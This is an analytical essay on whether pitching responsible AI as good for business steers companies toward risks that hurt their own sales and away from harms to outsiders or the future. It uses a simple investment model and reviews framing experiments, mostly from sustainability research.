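# Does selling AI safety as good for business change which risks organizations address?

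## The pitch, the worry and what would count as evidence

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide which of its possible harms to prevent and how much to spend on preventing them. They usually call this work responsible AI (RAI), which covers fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and related concerns. RAI staff often depend on budgets and deadlines that product teams set, so much of their job is persuasion. They can justify the same safety measure by what the company owes to other people, which is a responsibility appeal, or by the money it should earn or save, which is a business case. The business-enabler pitch, a business case now widely used for AI, is that organizations that manage the risks well will adopt AI faster, sell more or lose less.

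Ganapini and Butalid (2025), in *Responsible AI as a Business Necessity*, make the pitch about as directly as anyone. Ganapini is a philosopher; Butalid co-founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and works in business development at the company Metrika. They want companies to see AI ethics as "a strategic business advantage that enhances continuity, reduces operational risk" and protects the brand. They argue that companies with automated tools for monitoring AI risk run more efficiently, and that mature risk management allows "faster and more reliable deployment". Part of their evidence is a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, which they say lists immature risk management among the causes of failed AI projects. That evidence concerns losses to the companies that paid for the projects, and has little bearing on AI systems that succeed for the company but harm other people.

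### Who makes the pitch, and why

Consultancies, which sell advice on responsible AI (RAI), have argued for years that it is good for business. Boston Consulting Group's *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk* (Mills, Singer and colleagues, 2022) drew on a survey of more than 1,000 executives to argue that companies should treat RAI as an "enabler". Half of the companies it classes as leaders in RAI said RAI had given them better products and services, against 19% of the rest; 43% credited it with faster innovation, against 17%. EY's *Why responsible AI has become a growth strategy* presents speed and safety as reinforcing each other. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* says RAI spending "is not a tax on innovation", and PwC found that nearly 60% of executives think RAI raises returns and efficiency. A 2026 *Suits The C-Suite* column in the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld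 says RAI "shouldn't be considered a brake".

The evidence for these claims is weaker than their tone suggests. McKinsey's claim rests on a survey of about 500 organizations, in which those investing $25 million or more in RAI were far more likely to report large benefits from AI. Companies that can spend that much on RAI are probably big, and may well be good at using AI for other reasons. The leaders BCG cites were reporting on the benefits of their own programs.

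The UK government also makes this pitch in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which promotes ways to measure, evaluate and communicate whether an AI system deserves trust. The roadmap calls this AI assurance and argues that it builds confidence, which leads to more adoption and then growth. According to the roadmap, 524 British companies sell assurance, and the industry was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 and will be worth £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adoption come down. Those figures measure sales of assurance and don't show how much harm it prevents. The roadmap also cites an estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

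Among AI developers, Anthropic is the usual example. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, profiled the company for *Fortune* under the subheading "Safety leads to sales". In the profile, chief executive Dario Amodei described "synergies" between safety research and what corporate customers want, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Two months later, he sounded less comfortable when he said in a podcast interview, reported by Fortune (2026), that Anthropic faces enormous commercial pressure and that "[we] make it even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff". The two remarks are consistent if only some safety work helps sales.

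Telling executives that a harm is wrong may not persuade them. Ganapini and Butalid think that principles and policy debates "often fail to resonate" with the people who decide how a company uses AI. RAI staff tend to agree, for a slightly different reason. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 practitioners and found that companies rarely oppose the work but put more urgent things first. One participant, from a finance company, doubted that any company would care much about responsible AI "until it starts hurting their wallets". So staff make their case in terms of business goals. Another participant described approaching a team that wanted to collect as much data as possible and telling its members that a more transparent product would get people to talk more, "and that means more data for us". This gave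 the team a reason to be transparent, but it also implied that collecting more data was a fine thing to want.

Some academics have reached a similar position. *Strategies for Designing Responsibly within a Capitalist Enterprise* (Xie, Eslami and Zimmerman, 2026) gives the example of dark patterns, interface tricks that push people into buying or staying. Researchers have criticized these for years, but companies keep using them because they improve the metrics companies use to measure success. The paper asks designers to replace "ethics vs. business" with "ethics and business" by generating many alternatives and looking for one that earns as much and does less harm. This is sensible advice when such an alternative exists, but it doesn't resolve the conflict when every harmless option earns less.

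The often-repeated premise that moral arguments fail with executives is also open to doubt. One practitioner whom Wang and colleagues interviewed said that appeals to people's morals often worked. Bowles, a consultant who assembles business cases for responsible technology, reports in *The business case caveat* that resistance to ethical reasons is common among mid-to-senior managers but less so among top leaders. Two people's impressions are weak evidence, but the opposite view also rests largely on impressions.

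### The worry, and three classes of risk

Bowles warns in the business cases he prepares that if every argument for ethics is financial, "you've no grounds to object" when somebody eventually proposes something harmful and very profitable.

The worry can arise even when no one proposes anything harmful. If executives pay for risk management because it speeds up adoption, they will pay to manage the risks that slow adoption down and leave other risks for later. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Some of the studies describe companies that adopt ethical practices only where these suit the business, and practitioners in many of the studies thought profit arguments were more likely to produce surface-level compliance than real change. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026),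 a case study of OpenAI, cites earlier scholarship arguing that companies favor words such as "safety" and "trust" and leave out the language of justice, which causes more trouble inside an institution.

Testing the worry requires a way to sort risks. Adoption risks are those that would slow or stop an organization's own use or sale of AI, including wrong outputs, security breaches, fines and bad press. In a typical case, a customer-service chatbot quotes the wrong refund policy, customers complain, the press may report it, and the company switches the chatbot off.

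Outsider risks fall mainly on people who are neither the organization's owners nor its customers. For example, a navigation app might save drivers four minutes by sending them down a residential street. This benefits the drivers and the company, but the residents, who may never have installed the app, get the noise and traffic. Employees also count as outsiders under this definition, so job losses from automation are an outsider risk.

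Long-term risks are those whose harm would mostly come after the period over which the organization plans and answers for its results. Suppose a law firm hands its junior lawyers' drafting to AI. It saves money this year and next, but in ten years it has few senior lawyers who learned to draft. The firm itself bears this harm, so a long-term risk need not be an outsider risk. Some risks are both long-term and outsider risks, such as the possibility that developers lose control of a very capable AI system.

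The classes overlap. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects qualified applicants from one group harms outsiders, since the applicants are neither owners nor customers. It can also bring a lawsuit and bad press, which makes it an adoption risk as well. Mills and colleagues open their case for RAI with biased hiring, as an example of AI that makes headlines. Heavy spending on bias testing therefore doesn't show that a company cares about outsiders in general, because it may care only about those who can sue. A harder test is whether the company addresses risks to outsiders that wouldn't lead to a lawsuit, like the traffic on the residential street.

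Advocates of the pitch do pay some attention to outsiders. Ganapini and Butalid endorse consulting workers and labor organizations before a company automates the workers' jobs, arguing that early consultation reveals hidden risks. EY's article lists workforce displacement among the threats AI poses, but the controls it recommends are mostly measures such as kill switches, access limits and ways to roll back to an earlier version. These help when a system malfunctions or somebody misuses it, but they do little for a worker replaced by a system that works properly.

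### Amount, share and the alternative

The question "Does the pitch steer companies away from outsider risks?" combines three questions that can have different answers: whether the pitch raises total effort, whether it changes the share of effort each risk receives, and whether outsider risks would have received more effort without it.

An invented example shows the difference between the share of effort spent on outsider risks and the amount. Without the pitch, a firm spends 10 units of effort on AI risk, 5 of them on outsider risks. With the pitch, it spends 30 units, 6 of them on outsider risks. A critic could fairly say that the firm's safety program has turned toward its own interests, because the share spent on outsider risks has dropped from 50% to 20%. But the amount has risen from 5 units to 6, so an advocate could fairly say that outsiders are better off. The table adds two more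 cases.

| Case | Total effort | Effort on outsider risks | Outsider share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pitch | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Pitch raises everything | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Pitch also displaces outsider work | 30 | 4 | 13% |
| Responsibility appeal instead | 14 | 8 | 57% |

The third case is the only one in which the pitch leaves outsiders with less than if nobody had argued for anything. The last row is included because someone could have made a different argument. If a responsibility appeal would have won 14 units, with 8 for outsiders, then the pitch that won 30 left outsiders with 2 units fewer than the appeal would have, though still more than with no argument at all. Evidence that the pitch enlarges budgets doesn't rule out this loss, and a lower share for outsiders isn't enough to establish it.

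This pitch promises faster adoption, so if it works, the firm will run more AI. Suppose the number of AI systems doubles while effort on risks to outsiders rises from 5 units to 6. Effort per system then falls by 40%, and outsiders could end up worse protected even though total effort on those risks rose. How much this matters depends on whether the new systems carry similar risks and whether one safeguard can cover many of them.

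Growth arguments can also attract funding to address long-term risks. The UK roadmap emphasizes AI adoption, but it also includes an £11 million fund for new ways of assuring AI, with the stated aim of addressing risks from high-capability systems.

### The reason given and the incentives behind it

Even a clear shift in a company's priorities might have nothing to do with the pitch. In a hypothetical experiment, managers decide whether to pay for an audit of their hiring tool. Half read that the audit protects the company from lawsuits, and half read that applicants deserve a fair hearing. Both groups get the same facts about costs and legal exposure. If one group funds the audit more often, that is a framing effect, because the reason given changed the decision while the costs and benefits stayed the same. If the legislature then doubles the fine for discriminatory hiring and both groups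 fund the audit more often, that is an incentive effect, which would have happened whichever argument the managers read.

Commercial incentives around AI safety exist whether or not anybody pitches them. The British technology trade association techUK says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, a statement about the government's assurance plans, that investors now ask for assurance evidence before they invest and insurers consider assurance when deciding on coverage. An executive who responds to these demands is responding to a financial incentive rather than to a pitch. In practice, the two effects are hard to separate because a pitch often informs as well as persuades. An executive may first learn from a pitch that insurers have started asking about assurance.

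The right remedy depends on whether incentives or framing has more influence on which risks companies address. EY's article describes an incentive problem at companies whose growth targets reward shipping features quickly, which makes safety controls look like "a blocker to growth". EY recommends better controls, but also says companies "must reframe RAI" as a growth strategy. In the same article, Alex Pentland, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls for liability for damages when AI has provably caused harm. If incentives matter most, Pentland's proposal is more likely to help people outside the company than a change of wording. If framing has a large influence, advocates could improve matters with little effort by changing what they say.

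No single kind of evidence answers all of these questions. Theory can predict which risks a profit motive should lead managers to address, but not how strongly real managers follow that motive. Experiments are the best test of framing because they can keep the facts the same and vary only the reason given, though the decisions in them are usually small and hypothetical. Experiments are also scarce: Deng and colleagues counted only two controlled experiments, compared with 106 studies using interviews and 28 using surveys.

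Interviews show which arguments staff use and which they believe have worked, but they are weaker evidence about causes. A participant in the study by Wang and colleagues reported that fairness and privacy get "lots of great traction" while labor impacts are "murkier", as we would expect if the worry were right. But the participant attributed the difference to people's awareness of fairness and privacy. Surveys and company filings can show which risks get attention across many firms, and AI developers' research and commitments can show where some of the most consequential effort goes. Both come closer to measuring the share of attention or effort each risk gets, but neither separates the effect of framing from that of incentives. Workplace safety and diversity, where managers have heard much the same pitch for decades, offer a longer record, which may or may not carry over to AI.

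## Why a commercial reason should favor some risks over others

A company that cared about nothing but money would still pay for some AI safety. Which measures it paid for would depend on who bears the harm, when the harm arrives and what else the company gains by preventing it. In a simple model, the company funds a measure when

s × B × d + g > c

Here c is the cost of the measure, and B is the expected harm it avoids for everyone affected. A 1% chance of a $200 million loss, for example, counts as $2 million. The internalized share, s, is the fraction of that harm the company would bear through lost sales, fines, lawsuits or damage to its reputation. The discount for delay, d, equals 1 for immediate harm and shrinks toward zero for harm further off. Finally, g is any commercial side benefit, such as a contract the company wins because a customer wanted to see a safety certificate.

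A government deciding on behalf of everybody would set s to 1, because a harm matters whoever suffers it. It might also discount the future less than a company does.

### Three measures that cost the same

Suppose a company sells AI recruiting software to employers and is considering three safety measures, each costing $1 million and bringing no side benefit (g = 0). The first would reduce the software's wrong answers. Employers notice these and cancel their contracts, so the company bears 90% of the harm. The second would reduce bias against job applicants, who aren't customers and rarely learn why an employer turned them down, so the company bears only 10% of that harm. The third would prevent a harm 15 years away, say a shortage of experienced recruiters after software has taken over the junior jobs. The company would bear 20% of this harm, but it discounts future money at 12% a year,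 so a dollar in 15 years is worth about 18 cents today.

| Measure | Harm avoided (B) | Internalized share (s) | Discount (d) | Return to the company | Company's decision | Value to society, discounting at 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer wrong answers to customers | $2m | 0.9 | 1 | $1.8m | Funds | $2m |
| Less bias against applicants | $5m | 0.1 | 1 | $0.5m | Refuses | $5m |
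| Preventing a harm 15 years away | $20m | 0.2 | 0.18 | $0.73m | Refuses | $12.8m |

The company funds the measure that does the least good and refuses the other two. It refuses to prevent the 15-year harm because it bears only a fifth of that harm and discounts such a distant loss at 12%. Changing either figure alone would make the measure profitable. It would return $3.7 million if the company bore the whole harm at the same discount rate, or $2.6 million if the company still bore a fifth but discounted at 3%.

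A 12% rate is realistic. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) draws on about 7,000 figures that large companies gave in calls with financial analysts. The minimum return these companies required from a project averaged 3 percentage points above their cost of capital (roughly what their investors and lenders expect to earn). When a company raised its required return, its investment fell the following year.

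That margin can determine whether a long-term measure is approved. *Sticky Discount Rates* (Fukui, Gormsen and Huber, 2025) quotes the software company Intuit telling analysts in 2014 that its cost of capital was about 9 or 9.5% but that it required a 15% return. At 9.5%, preventing the 15-year harm would return $1.03 million and narrowly pass, but at 15% it would return $0.49 million and fail. Many companies add no such margin, though. AFP (2026), an association of finance professionals, found that 62% of organizations use the cost of capital itself as their standard.

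### Changing the incentives

Suppose a new law lets applicants sue over biased software, and the internalized share of that harm rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The return on reducing bias rises from $0.5 million to $1.5 million, so the company funds it. Safety spending doubles to $2 million, and half of it now protects outsiders, up from none. This is an incentive effect, which would happen even if no one made a business case. If the RAI staff happened to make one that year, it would be a mistake to credit their argument for the change.

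Because the model treats each measure separately, it predicts that companies will neglect outsider risks, but not that work on adoption risks will displace work on them. That would happen only if money or staff were limited. If the company had one safety team that could take on only one of the three jobs, it would choose reducing bias only if that returned more than the $1.8 million available from reducing wrong answers. This would require an internalized share above 0.36, and the new law wouldn't be strong enough to produce it.

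A company also can't lose more to liability than it is worth. If a company worth $10 billion risks causing a $200 billion disaster, it would bear at most 5% of the damage, even if it were legally liable for all of it. So commercial incentives may be weakest, relative to the harm, for the largest harms.

Side benefits, like liability, can make it profitable to reduce a risk. If employers began to ask for evidence of bias testing, and this brought in $0.6 million, reducing bias would return $1.1 million and pass the test even though applicants still couldn't sue. Much of the business-enabler pitch consists of claims that g is larger than executives think.

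However, g depends on what customers see, while B depends on what happens to the people harmed. *Moving beyond "the" business case* (Busch, Barnett and colleagues, 2023), which brings together critics and defenders of business cases for sustainability, gives the example of forest certification. Companies benefit from certification mainly through consumers' impressions, which they can often improve with symbolic gestures. IKEA has a strong reputation for sustainable forestry but hasn't managed to keep illegal timber out of its supply chains. An AI company could similarly win customers with a certificate that did little for applicants.

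### How the pitch could add to the effect

The pitch itself matters only if there is also a framing effect. There can be one because real managers care about more than profit. Let m be the amount they would spend on a measure just because they think it is right. They now fund a measure when s × B × d + g + m > c.

Suppose that, before the new law, the managers care enough about applicants to spend m = $0.6 million beyond any commercial return. Reducing bias is then worth $1.1 million to them, and they fund it. If the pitch gets them to think of safety purely as an investment, and m falls to $0.3 million, the total drops to $0.8 million and they refuse. This weakening of a moral reason by a financial one is called crowding out. It doesn't affect the measure that reduces wrong answers, because that measure's commercial return covers its cost. So even if managers came to care less about everybody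 equally, the people who lost protection would mostly be outsiders and people in the future.

The evidence that business-case thinking weakens moral motives is indirect. Hafenbrädl and Waeger (2017), in *Ideology and the Micro-Foundations of CSR*, examined executives' belief in the business case for corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning companies' social and environmental programs. According to IESE's *Social responsibility* (2017), a summary from Hafenbrädl's business school, the researchers ran four studies of executives and students. They measured belief in the business case with a prediction game and compared it with people's views of the market economy and their decisions about CSR. People who saw the market economy as fair were more likely to believe that CSR pays, but no more likely to engage in it. Hafenbrädl and Waeger attribute this to their feeling less of the guilt and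 moral outrage that would otherwise push them to act.

The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Most Executives Believe in the Business Case for CSR* lists three assumptions behind selling CSR to executives: that most don't believe in the business case, that evidence would convince them, and that once convinced they would invest. In Hafenbrädl and Waeger's studies, executives generally already believed in the business case, which contradicts the first assumption and casts doubt on the third.

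But the result doesn't give critics of the pitch much support either. It compares people with different views of the market, who often had different educations too, so it doesn't show that hearing a business case makes anyone care less. If believing that CSR pays has little effect on what executives do, hearing that argument may not distort their priorities much. Or the belief may encourage spending while weaker moral emotions cancel out the effect, which is how IESE interprets the findings. In that case, a pitch that convinced executives without weakening their moral emotions could do some good.

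The pitch might also change a company's rule for approving proposals. If RAI staff win their first budget by promising a return, executives may reasonably ask for the expected return on every later proposal. In the model, such a rule sets m to zero, however much the managers care.

*The business case for sustainability* (Schifeling and Etzion, 2024) reviews research on how business cases affect environmental programs. A business case may get a company to install efficient lighting but not to give up fossil fuels. Opponents of a proposal can demand a financial case for something that is hard to price, and so defeat it without arguing against it. Executives who want to avoid uncomfortable arguments can do the same. Schifeling and Etzion also point out that few organizations have profit as their only goal. In organizations with other goals, a strict financial test rules out arguments that might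 have worked.

Even when a company considers a proposal on financial grounds, the proposal needs numbers, which are easier to produce for some risks than for others. The recruiting company can count complaints and canceled contracts from employers, but it never hears from most of the applicants its software rejects. Suppose the new law has raised the true return on reducing bias to $1.5 million, but the staff can document only half of it. The finance department sees a return of $0.75 million and refuses to fund the work. A demand for measurable returns can therefore weaken a good incentive as well as a moral motive. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has described a related problem in industrial safety, where a focus on frequent minor injuries can draw attention away from rare major accidents.

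Managers may never consider some risks, let alone calculate whether addressing them would be profitable. *Cognitive frames in corporate sustainability* (Hahn, Pinkse and colleagues, 2014) contrasts two ways managers can think about social and environmental problems. In a business-case frame, managers look for problems they can make money by solving. In a paradoxical frame, they accept that the two goals often conflict and try to keep both in view. Hahn and colleagues argue that the frame affects which information managers look for, how they interpret it and which responses they consider. Managers with a business-case frame look at fewer issues but in more depth. At the recruiting company, they might know a great deal about error rates but never have asked what happens to rejected applicants.

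If this is right, the pitch could narrow a company's priorities even when every decision is sensible, because the neglected risks never come up for a decision. But Hahn and colleagues offer only a theory and do not measure how much the frames matter. They also don't present paradoxical thinking as a solution. They are trying to explain why managers rarely push for radical change at all, and a manager who sees conflicts everywhere may be too cautious to do much about any of them.

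Finally, a company that supports safety work because of its returns may stop when those returns fall. Suppose the company started its bias work because employers were asking for it, which made g worth $0.6 million. In a recession, employers care more about price, and g falls to $0.1 million. The measure now returns $0.6 million and the company drops it, although applicants need it as much as before. Schifeling and Etzion argue that abandoning a program is the rational response when its business case no longer holds. A company may also drop a safety program whose returns haven't fallen if it finds a more profitable use for the money. Busch and colleagues note that BP and Shell backtracked on their climate pledges while high gas prices were earning them windfall profits.

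A company that had never heard a pitch might do the same, since lower returns change its incentives. The pitch makes things worse only if appealing to responsibility would have won longer-lasting support, and it isn't obvious that it would have. Schifeling and Etzion also describe how JPMorgan, BlackRock and other large asset managers left Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition on climate change, after pressure from Republican politicians. They see this as a retreat to the safety of the business case, which suggests that commitments that go beyond the business case can be fragile too.

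### The case for starting with what pays

Advocates can reply that the model leaves out how a company's first safety project makes the next one easier. A small, profitable project gives the company staff, tools and a record of success that it can use again. Management scholars call such projects "small wins."

In the model, a small win lowers the cost, c, of later measures. To reduce wrong answers, the recruiting company hires engineers and builds software that runs thousands of test cases. If the same people and software can also test for bias, the cost of bias testing falls from $1 million to $0.4 million. The return is still only $0.5 million, but it now exceeds the cost. The earlier, more self-interested project therefore leads the company to protect applicants without a new law or an appeal to conscience.

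The size of this effect depends on how much the risks have in common. Preventing the 15-year harm would pass if its cost fell below $0.73 million, but software for testing answers probably does little to preserve a career path for junior recruiters. Small wins should lead most easily to work on outsider risks that need the same technical skills, such as bias or leaks of other people's data, and less easily to work on job losses.

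Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame and IBM try to count these later benefits in *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics*. They add up three kinds of return: direct financial gains, gains from a better reputation, and new capabilities the company can reuse. They treat these capabilities as a "real option," a small investment that gives a company more choices later.

In their invented example, a company spends $1 million on a platform for managing AI risk and so avoids a $6 million fine the following year. The net return is 440% after discounting, and favorable press worth $0.5 million raises it to 485%. The company then spends another $0.3 million to use the platform for software testing as well, which saves $0.5 million. This reuse leaves the company about $150,000 better off after discounting, but it lowers the percentage return to 385% because the investment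 is larger. A company that ranked projects by percentage return might therefore skip the reuse, even though the small-wins argument relies on it.

The example also assumes that the company would certainly have paid the fine without the platform. If the chance of a fine were below about 19%, the expected fine wouldn't cover the platform's cost. The number of people the AI system would have hurt affects the calculation only through the size of the fine and the press coverage. Bevilacqua and colleagues acknowledge that no data yet support their framework, and they suggest that companies may need to consider a wider set of people when they assess returns.

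They expect privacy work to bring in revenue, but expect the return on reducing bias to be mostly intangible. A company that counted only direct financial gains would therefore tend to favor privacy over fairness. Their approach also counts reputation and capabilities, which helps outsiders by giving fairness work a better chance, but makes the estimates easier to inflate.

Another argument for the pitch is that many companies have no safety budget for it to distort. Companies don't always do what would be profitable. Schifeling and Etzion cite a 2009 McKinsey report that identified $1.2 trillion in profitable energy-efficiency measures that nobody had carried out. They use it to show that a business case isn't enough to make companies act, but it also shows that persuasion can help. The recruiting company's executives will refuse to spend $1 million on wrong answers if they believe the problem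 costs them $0.5 million, but they will probably pay if a pitch shows them that the true figure is $1.8 million. Applicants lose nothing if the executives would otherwise have spent nothing on them.

Looking for a business case can also lead to better ideas. Schifeling and Etzion mention a long-running program at the manufacturer 3M that encourages staff to find changes that reduce both waste and costs. Xie and colleagues want AI designers to search in the same way. They argue that ethical designs that ignore business value go unused, and that regulation is too slow to prevent the harm in the meantime. In the model, a design that could prevent $5 million of harm prevents none if no company adopts it, so a design that prevents $2 million and gets used is better.

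That is a strong argument about what to offer a company, but Xie and colleagues also want conference reviewers to give explicit credit to research that fits companies' constraints. University researchers are among the few people who can work on harms that no company would pay to prevent. If commercial feasibility became a common test of their work too, those harms could get less attention in universities, where they now get the most. Xie and colleagues say they don't want existing responsible AI research to lose priority. Their position paper doesn't test whether designs made to suit companies' finances reach more users.

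Small wins may also change companies' incentives. Busch and colleagues describe how entrepreneurs first developed wind and solar power in market niches and showed that it could work at scale. This gave policymakers the confidence to introduce feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for renewable electricity. If a few AI companies found bias testing profitable and effective, legislators might be more willing to require it, and every company would then bear a larger share of the losses caused by bias in its systems. But companies can also cite their voluntary programs as a reason against regulation.

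Schifeling and Etzion describe a similar change that can occur within companies. A company starts with clearly profitable projects, then adopts broader goals and standards, such as a net-zero emissions target. The company can then approve a marginally profitable project because it helps meet the target. But many companies get stuck partway, and some go back to judging projects only by their returns.

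Staff could also make both arguments at once. *Making Sense of AI Ethics and Governance Investments* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Berente and colleagues, 2025) is a qualitative study of how managers in several sectors think about AI ethics. Several of its researchers also developed the return-on-investment framework. The study found some reasoning based on values and some based on business goals, concluded that neither is enough on its own, and recommends combining the two. In the model, a combined argument would be best if it pointed out the commercial return without reducing m. But mentioning money might also weaken the moral argument, and we can't determine which happens from a qualitative study.

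### What each account predicts

If incentives alone determine which risks companies address, how RAI staff argue for a proposal makes no difference as long as managers have the same facts. Companies would attend to applicants when applicants can sue or customers ask questions, and neglect them otherwise.

If the critics are right, managers who hear a financial reason will be less willing to protect outsiders than managers who hear a responsibility appeal, even when the costs and benefits are identical. The gap should be small for measures that easily pay for themselves, since those don't depend on moral support. Rode and colleagues reported that making the business case can backfire in an experiment on sustainability. We would also expect RAI staff in companies to describe giving up on proposals because they couldn't put a price on the harm.

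If the small-wins argument is right, a company's priorities should broaden with experience. A company that began with chatbot errors should later spend more on bias, using some of the same staff and tools. Spending on risks to outsiders should rise first, and its share of the safety budget might rise later. If companies with ten-year-old safety programs still work only on risks to their own sales, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

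Both critics and advocates expect a young program to concentrate on adoption risks, so finding that most companies do this today would do little to show which side is right. Following the same companies for several years would be more informative, especially through a period when safety work stops helping sales. Critics would expect work on outsider risks to be among the first things companies cut, while advocates would expect more of it to survive because the tools would already exist and the work would be cheap to continue.

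## Experiments that vary the reason given

Critics predict that presenting AI safety as good for business will make managers less willing to protect outsiders, mainly where the protection doesn't pay for itself. Researchers have run experiments on environmental spending that come close to testing this. They are relevant to AI safety because much of the harm from pollution also falls on outsiders or arrives late.

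### Investments that don't pay

Rode, Heinz and colleagues (2021), in *How to encourage business professionals to adopt sustainable practices?*, recruited 210 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies. All of them worked for a company or government organization, or ran their own business. The researchers randomly assigned them to get videos and arguments that made the business case for sustainability, a responsibility appeal, or, in the control group, neither. In *Encouraging Sustainability*, an article on the business school website INSEAD Knowledge, the researchers also describe a writing exercise that asked for two concrete examples of where and why the participant's own organization had a responsibility to improve its environmental performance.

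All participants then answered questions about their motivation to promote sustainability at work and said how inclined they were to approve several investments at a hypothetical company. The investments varied in cost, how much they helped the company's reputation and how much they helped the environment.

People who had heard the business case reported no stronger motivation or intention to act than those who had heard the responsibility appeal, and they were no more likely to approve investments that brought financial and reputational gains. But when an investment lost money and did nothing for the company's reputation, their approval fell much further than the other groups' did. The costs and benefits were the same for every group, so this is a framing effect. As critics of the business case would expect, it appeared for investments that people would approve only if they cared about the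 environment for its own sake.

How much this result counts against the business case depends on the comparison group. The paper's abstract compares the business case with the responsibility appeal. The whole gap between them could come from the responsibility appeal raising approval, in which case executives who hear a business case would be no less generous than those who hear nothing. The article in INSEAD Knowledge makes the stronger claim that approval also fell further in the business-case group than in the control group. If that is right, making no argument would have been better for the people who benefit from unprofitable measures than making the business case.

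Rode and colleagues think crowding out may explain the result, but a simpler explanation is possible. Participants in the business-case group had just been told that sustainability is worthwhile because it is good for business. When they then saw an investment that lost money and brought no good press, they could reasonably have decided that it failed this standard, while caring about the environment as much as ever. People outside the company are worse off under either explanation, but the remedy might differ, since it is probably easier to remind managers that some measures are worth doing at a loss than to restore a concern they no longer feel.

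The study is also small, with about 70 people in each group. At that size, it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, enough for the average member of one group to outscore roughly two-thirds of the other. The business case may therefore have raised motivation modestly without the study detecting it. The size of the main effect may also be overestimated, as tends to happen when small studies find significant effects.

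The participants came from 19 countries, but 71% were from the United Kingdom and 9% from the United States, which leaves about 42 people from the other 17. Slightly more than half were managers with authority over staff, budgets or purchasing. None of them spent real money, and they made their choices soon after hearing a single message. An executive hears many pitches over many months, so a real pitch might have less effect because other arguments dilute it, or more because it is repeated. People have argued about the environment for decades, so their views on it may be more settled than their views on AI.

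This experiment is still the most relevant of its kind, because it varied the reason and then let people choose among investments with different payoffs. Most other studies ask for support for one cause at a time, so they can measure which argument persuades people better, but not whether that argument changes which problems get support.

### Which argument is more persuasive

In the experiment by Rode and colleagues, the business case worked no better on the professionals, yet they believed it was the more effective way to engage companies. *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research showing that employees tend to believe the same when they raise social issues with their bosses. The paper's own studies suggest that employees are at least partly wrong.

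In one survey, researchers asked 141 working adults to recall a time when they had raised an important social issue with management. Almost half had done so, on subjects including local charities, racial issues at work and disaster relief. These employees reported the most success when they had used moral language and also presented the issue as a good fit with the organization's values and mission.

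People may remember their own arguments as more successful than they were, so another survey questioned both sides, in 88 pairs of an employee and a manager. The employees reported which arguments they had used. The managers rated how persuasive the employees had been and reported whether the organization had responded. Managers were again more likely to give time, money and attention to an issue when the employee had used moral language that fit the mission. Economic language or moral language alone was less effective.

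The advantage doesn't seem to have been large. In *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?*, a talk on early results from five studies, Mayer (2016) reported no effect for the business case and a positive relationship only "sometimes" for the moral one. The effectiveness ratings in a chart from the talk all lie between 5 and 6, so even the best combination of moral language and fit raised the rating by less than a point.

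A later experiment asked 170 adults to imagine that they were supervisors at a manufacturing company and that an employee had proposed a green technology. Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money* reports that these participants instead found the employee more persuasive when the argument was about economic benefit than when it was about morality. Mayer suggests that they may have answered according to how they thought managers ought to decide, based on profit.

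That is plausible, since people playing the role of a supervisor may act out a stereotype that real supervisors don't follow. But the conflict could also arise because the employees in the surveys weren't assigned their arguments. Rice Business' *Cause And Effect* gives the example of a campaign for clean drinking water, which would be easier to sell to managers at a water utility than at a paper mill. An employee of the utility can naturally say that clean water is the right thing to do and is what the company exists for. The managers there might have agreed just as readily to a business argument. The company's mission would then explain both the moral language and the success, and the language itself might have had no effect.

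The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. In the surveys, moral language did poorly when it didn't fit the company's values, and an ordinary manufacturer may have few values that an environmental argument would fit. In their abstract, Mayer and colleagues count a vignette experiment as support for their hypothesis. That finding and the result for economic framing could both hold if financial arguments worked better on average but moral arguments improved when they drew on the company's values. The experiments provide better evidence about causes and the surveys about real workplaces, but neither show that moral arguments generally beat financial ones.

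Mayer and colleagues also looked at why moral language worked when it did. They found that it made managers expect to feel guilty if they did nothing, but found no evidence that it inspired them to help others. This fits Hafenbrädl and Waeger's view that guilt helps push executives to act.

If moral appeals depend on fit with an organization's mission, they also favor some risks over others. A hospital group might respond more to a moral argument about patients whom a diagnostic AI system fails than to one about clerical workers who lose their jobs to a scheduling system, because its mission is to care for patients. Replacing the business-enabler pitch with a responsibility appeal would therefore most help the outsiders a company already claims to serve, while other outsiders might do badly under both.

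Luederitz, Animesh and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment on Facebook, reported in *Non-monetary narratives motivate businesses to engage with climate change*. They interviewed 13 owners of small and medium-sized Canadian businesses about why they had acted on climate change. Most owners had several reasons, so the researchers worked with copy editors to write three versions of each story. In one version the owner acted to make money, in another out of concern for the environment, children or the community, and in the third for reasons of personal achievement, such as a drive to excel or a love of challenges. Short versions ran as advertisements for ten days in 2021, with a button leading to the full story.

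The advertisements appeared in people's feeds 94,712 times and got 540 link clicks. The odds of a click were about 55% higher for the two non-monetary stories than for the monetary one (95% confidence interval 9% to 117%). If Facebook showed the three versions equally often, the monetary story got about 4 clicks per 1,000 views and the other two got 6 or 7 each.

Part of that advantage has nothing to do with responsibility, because stories about achievement did as well as stories about concern for others, and a business owner's love of a challenge doesn't necessarily involve concern for anyone else. The researchers also counted other clicks, such as those that expanded the text or enlarged the picture. By that measure, achievement stories beat money stories by 96%, while stories about concern for others beat money stories by only 20%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

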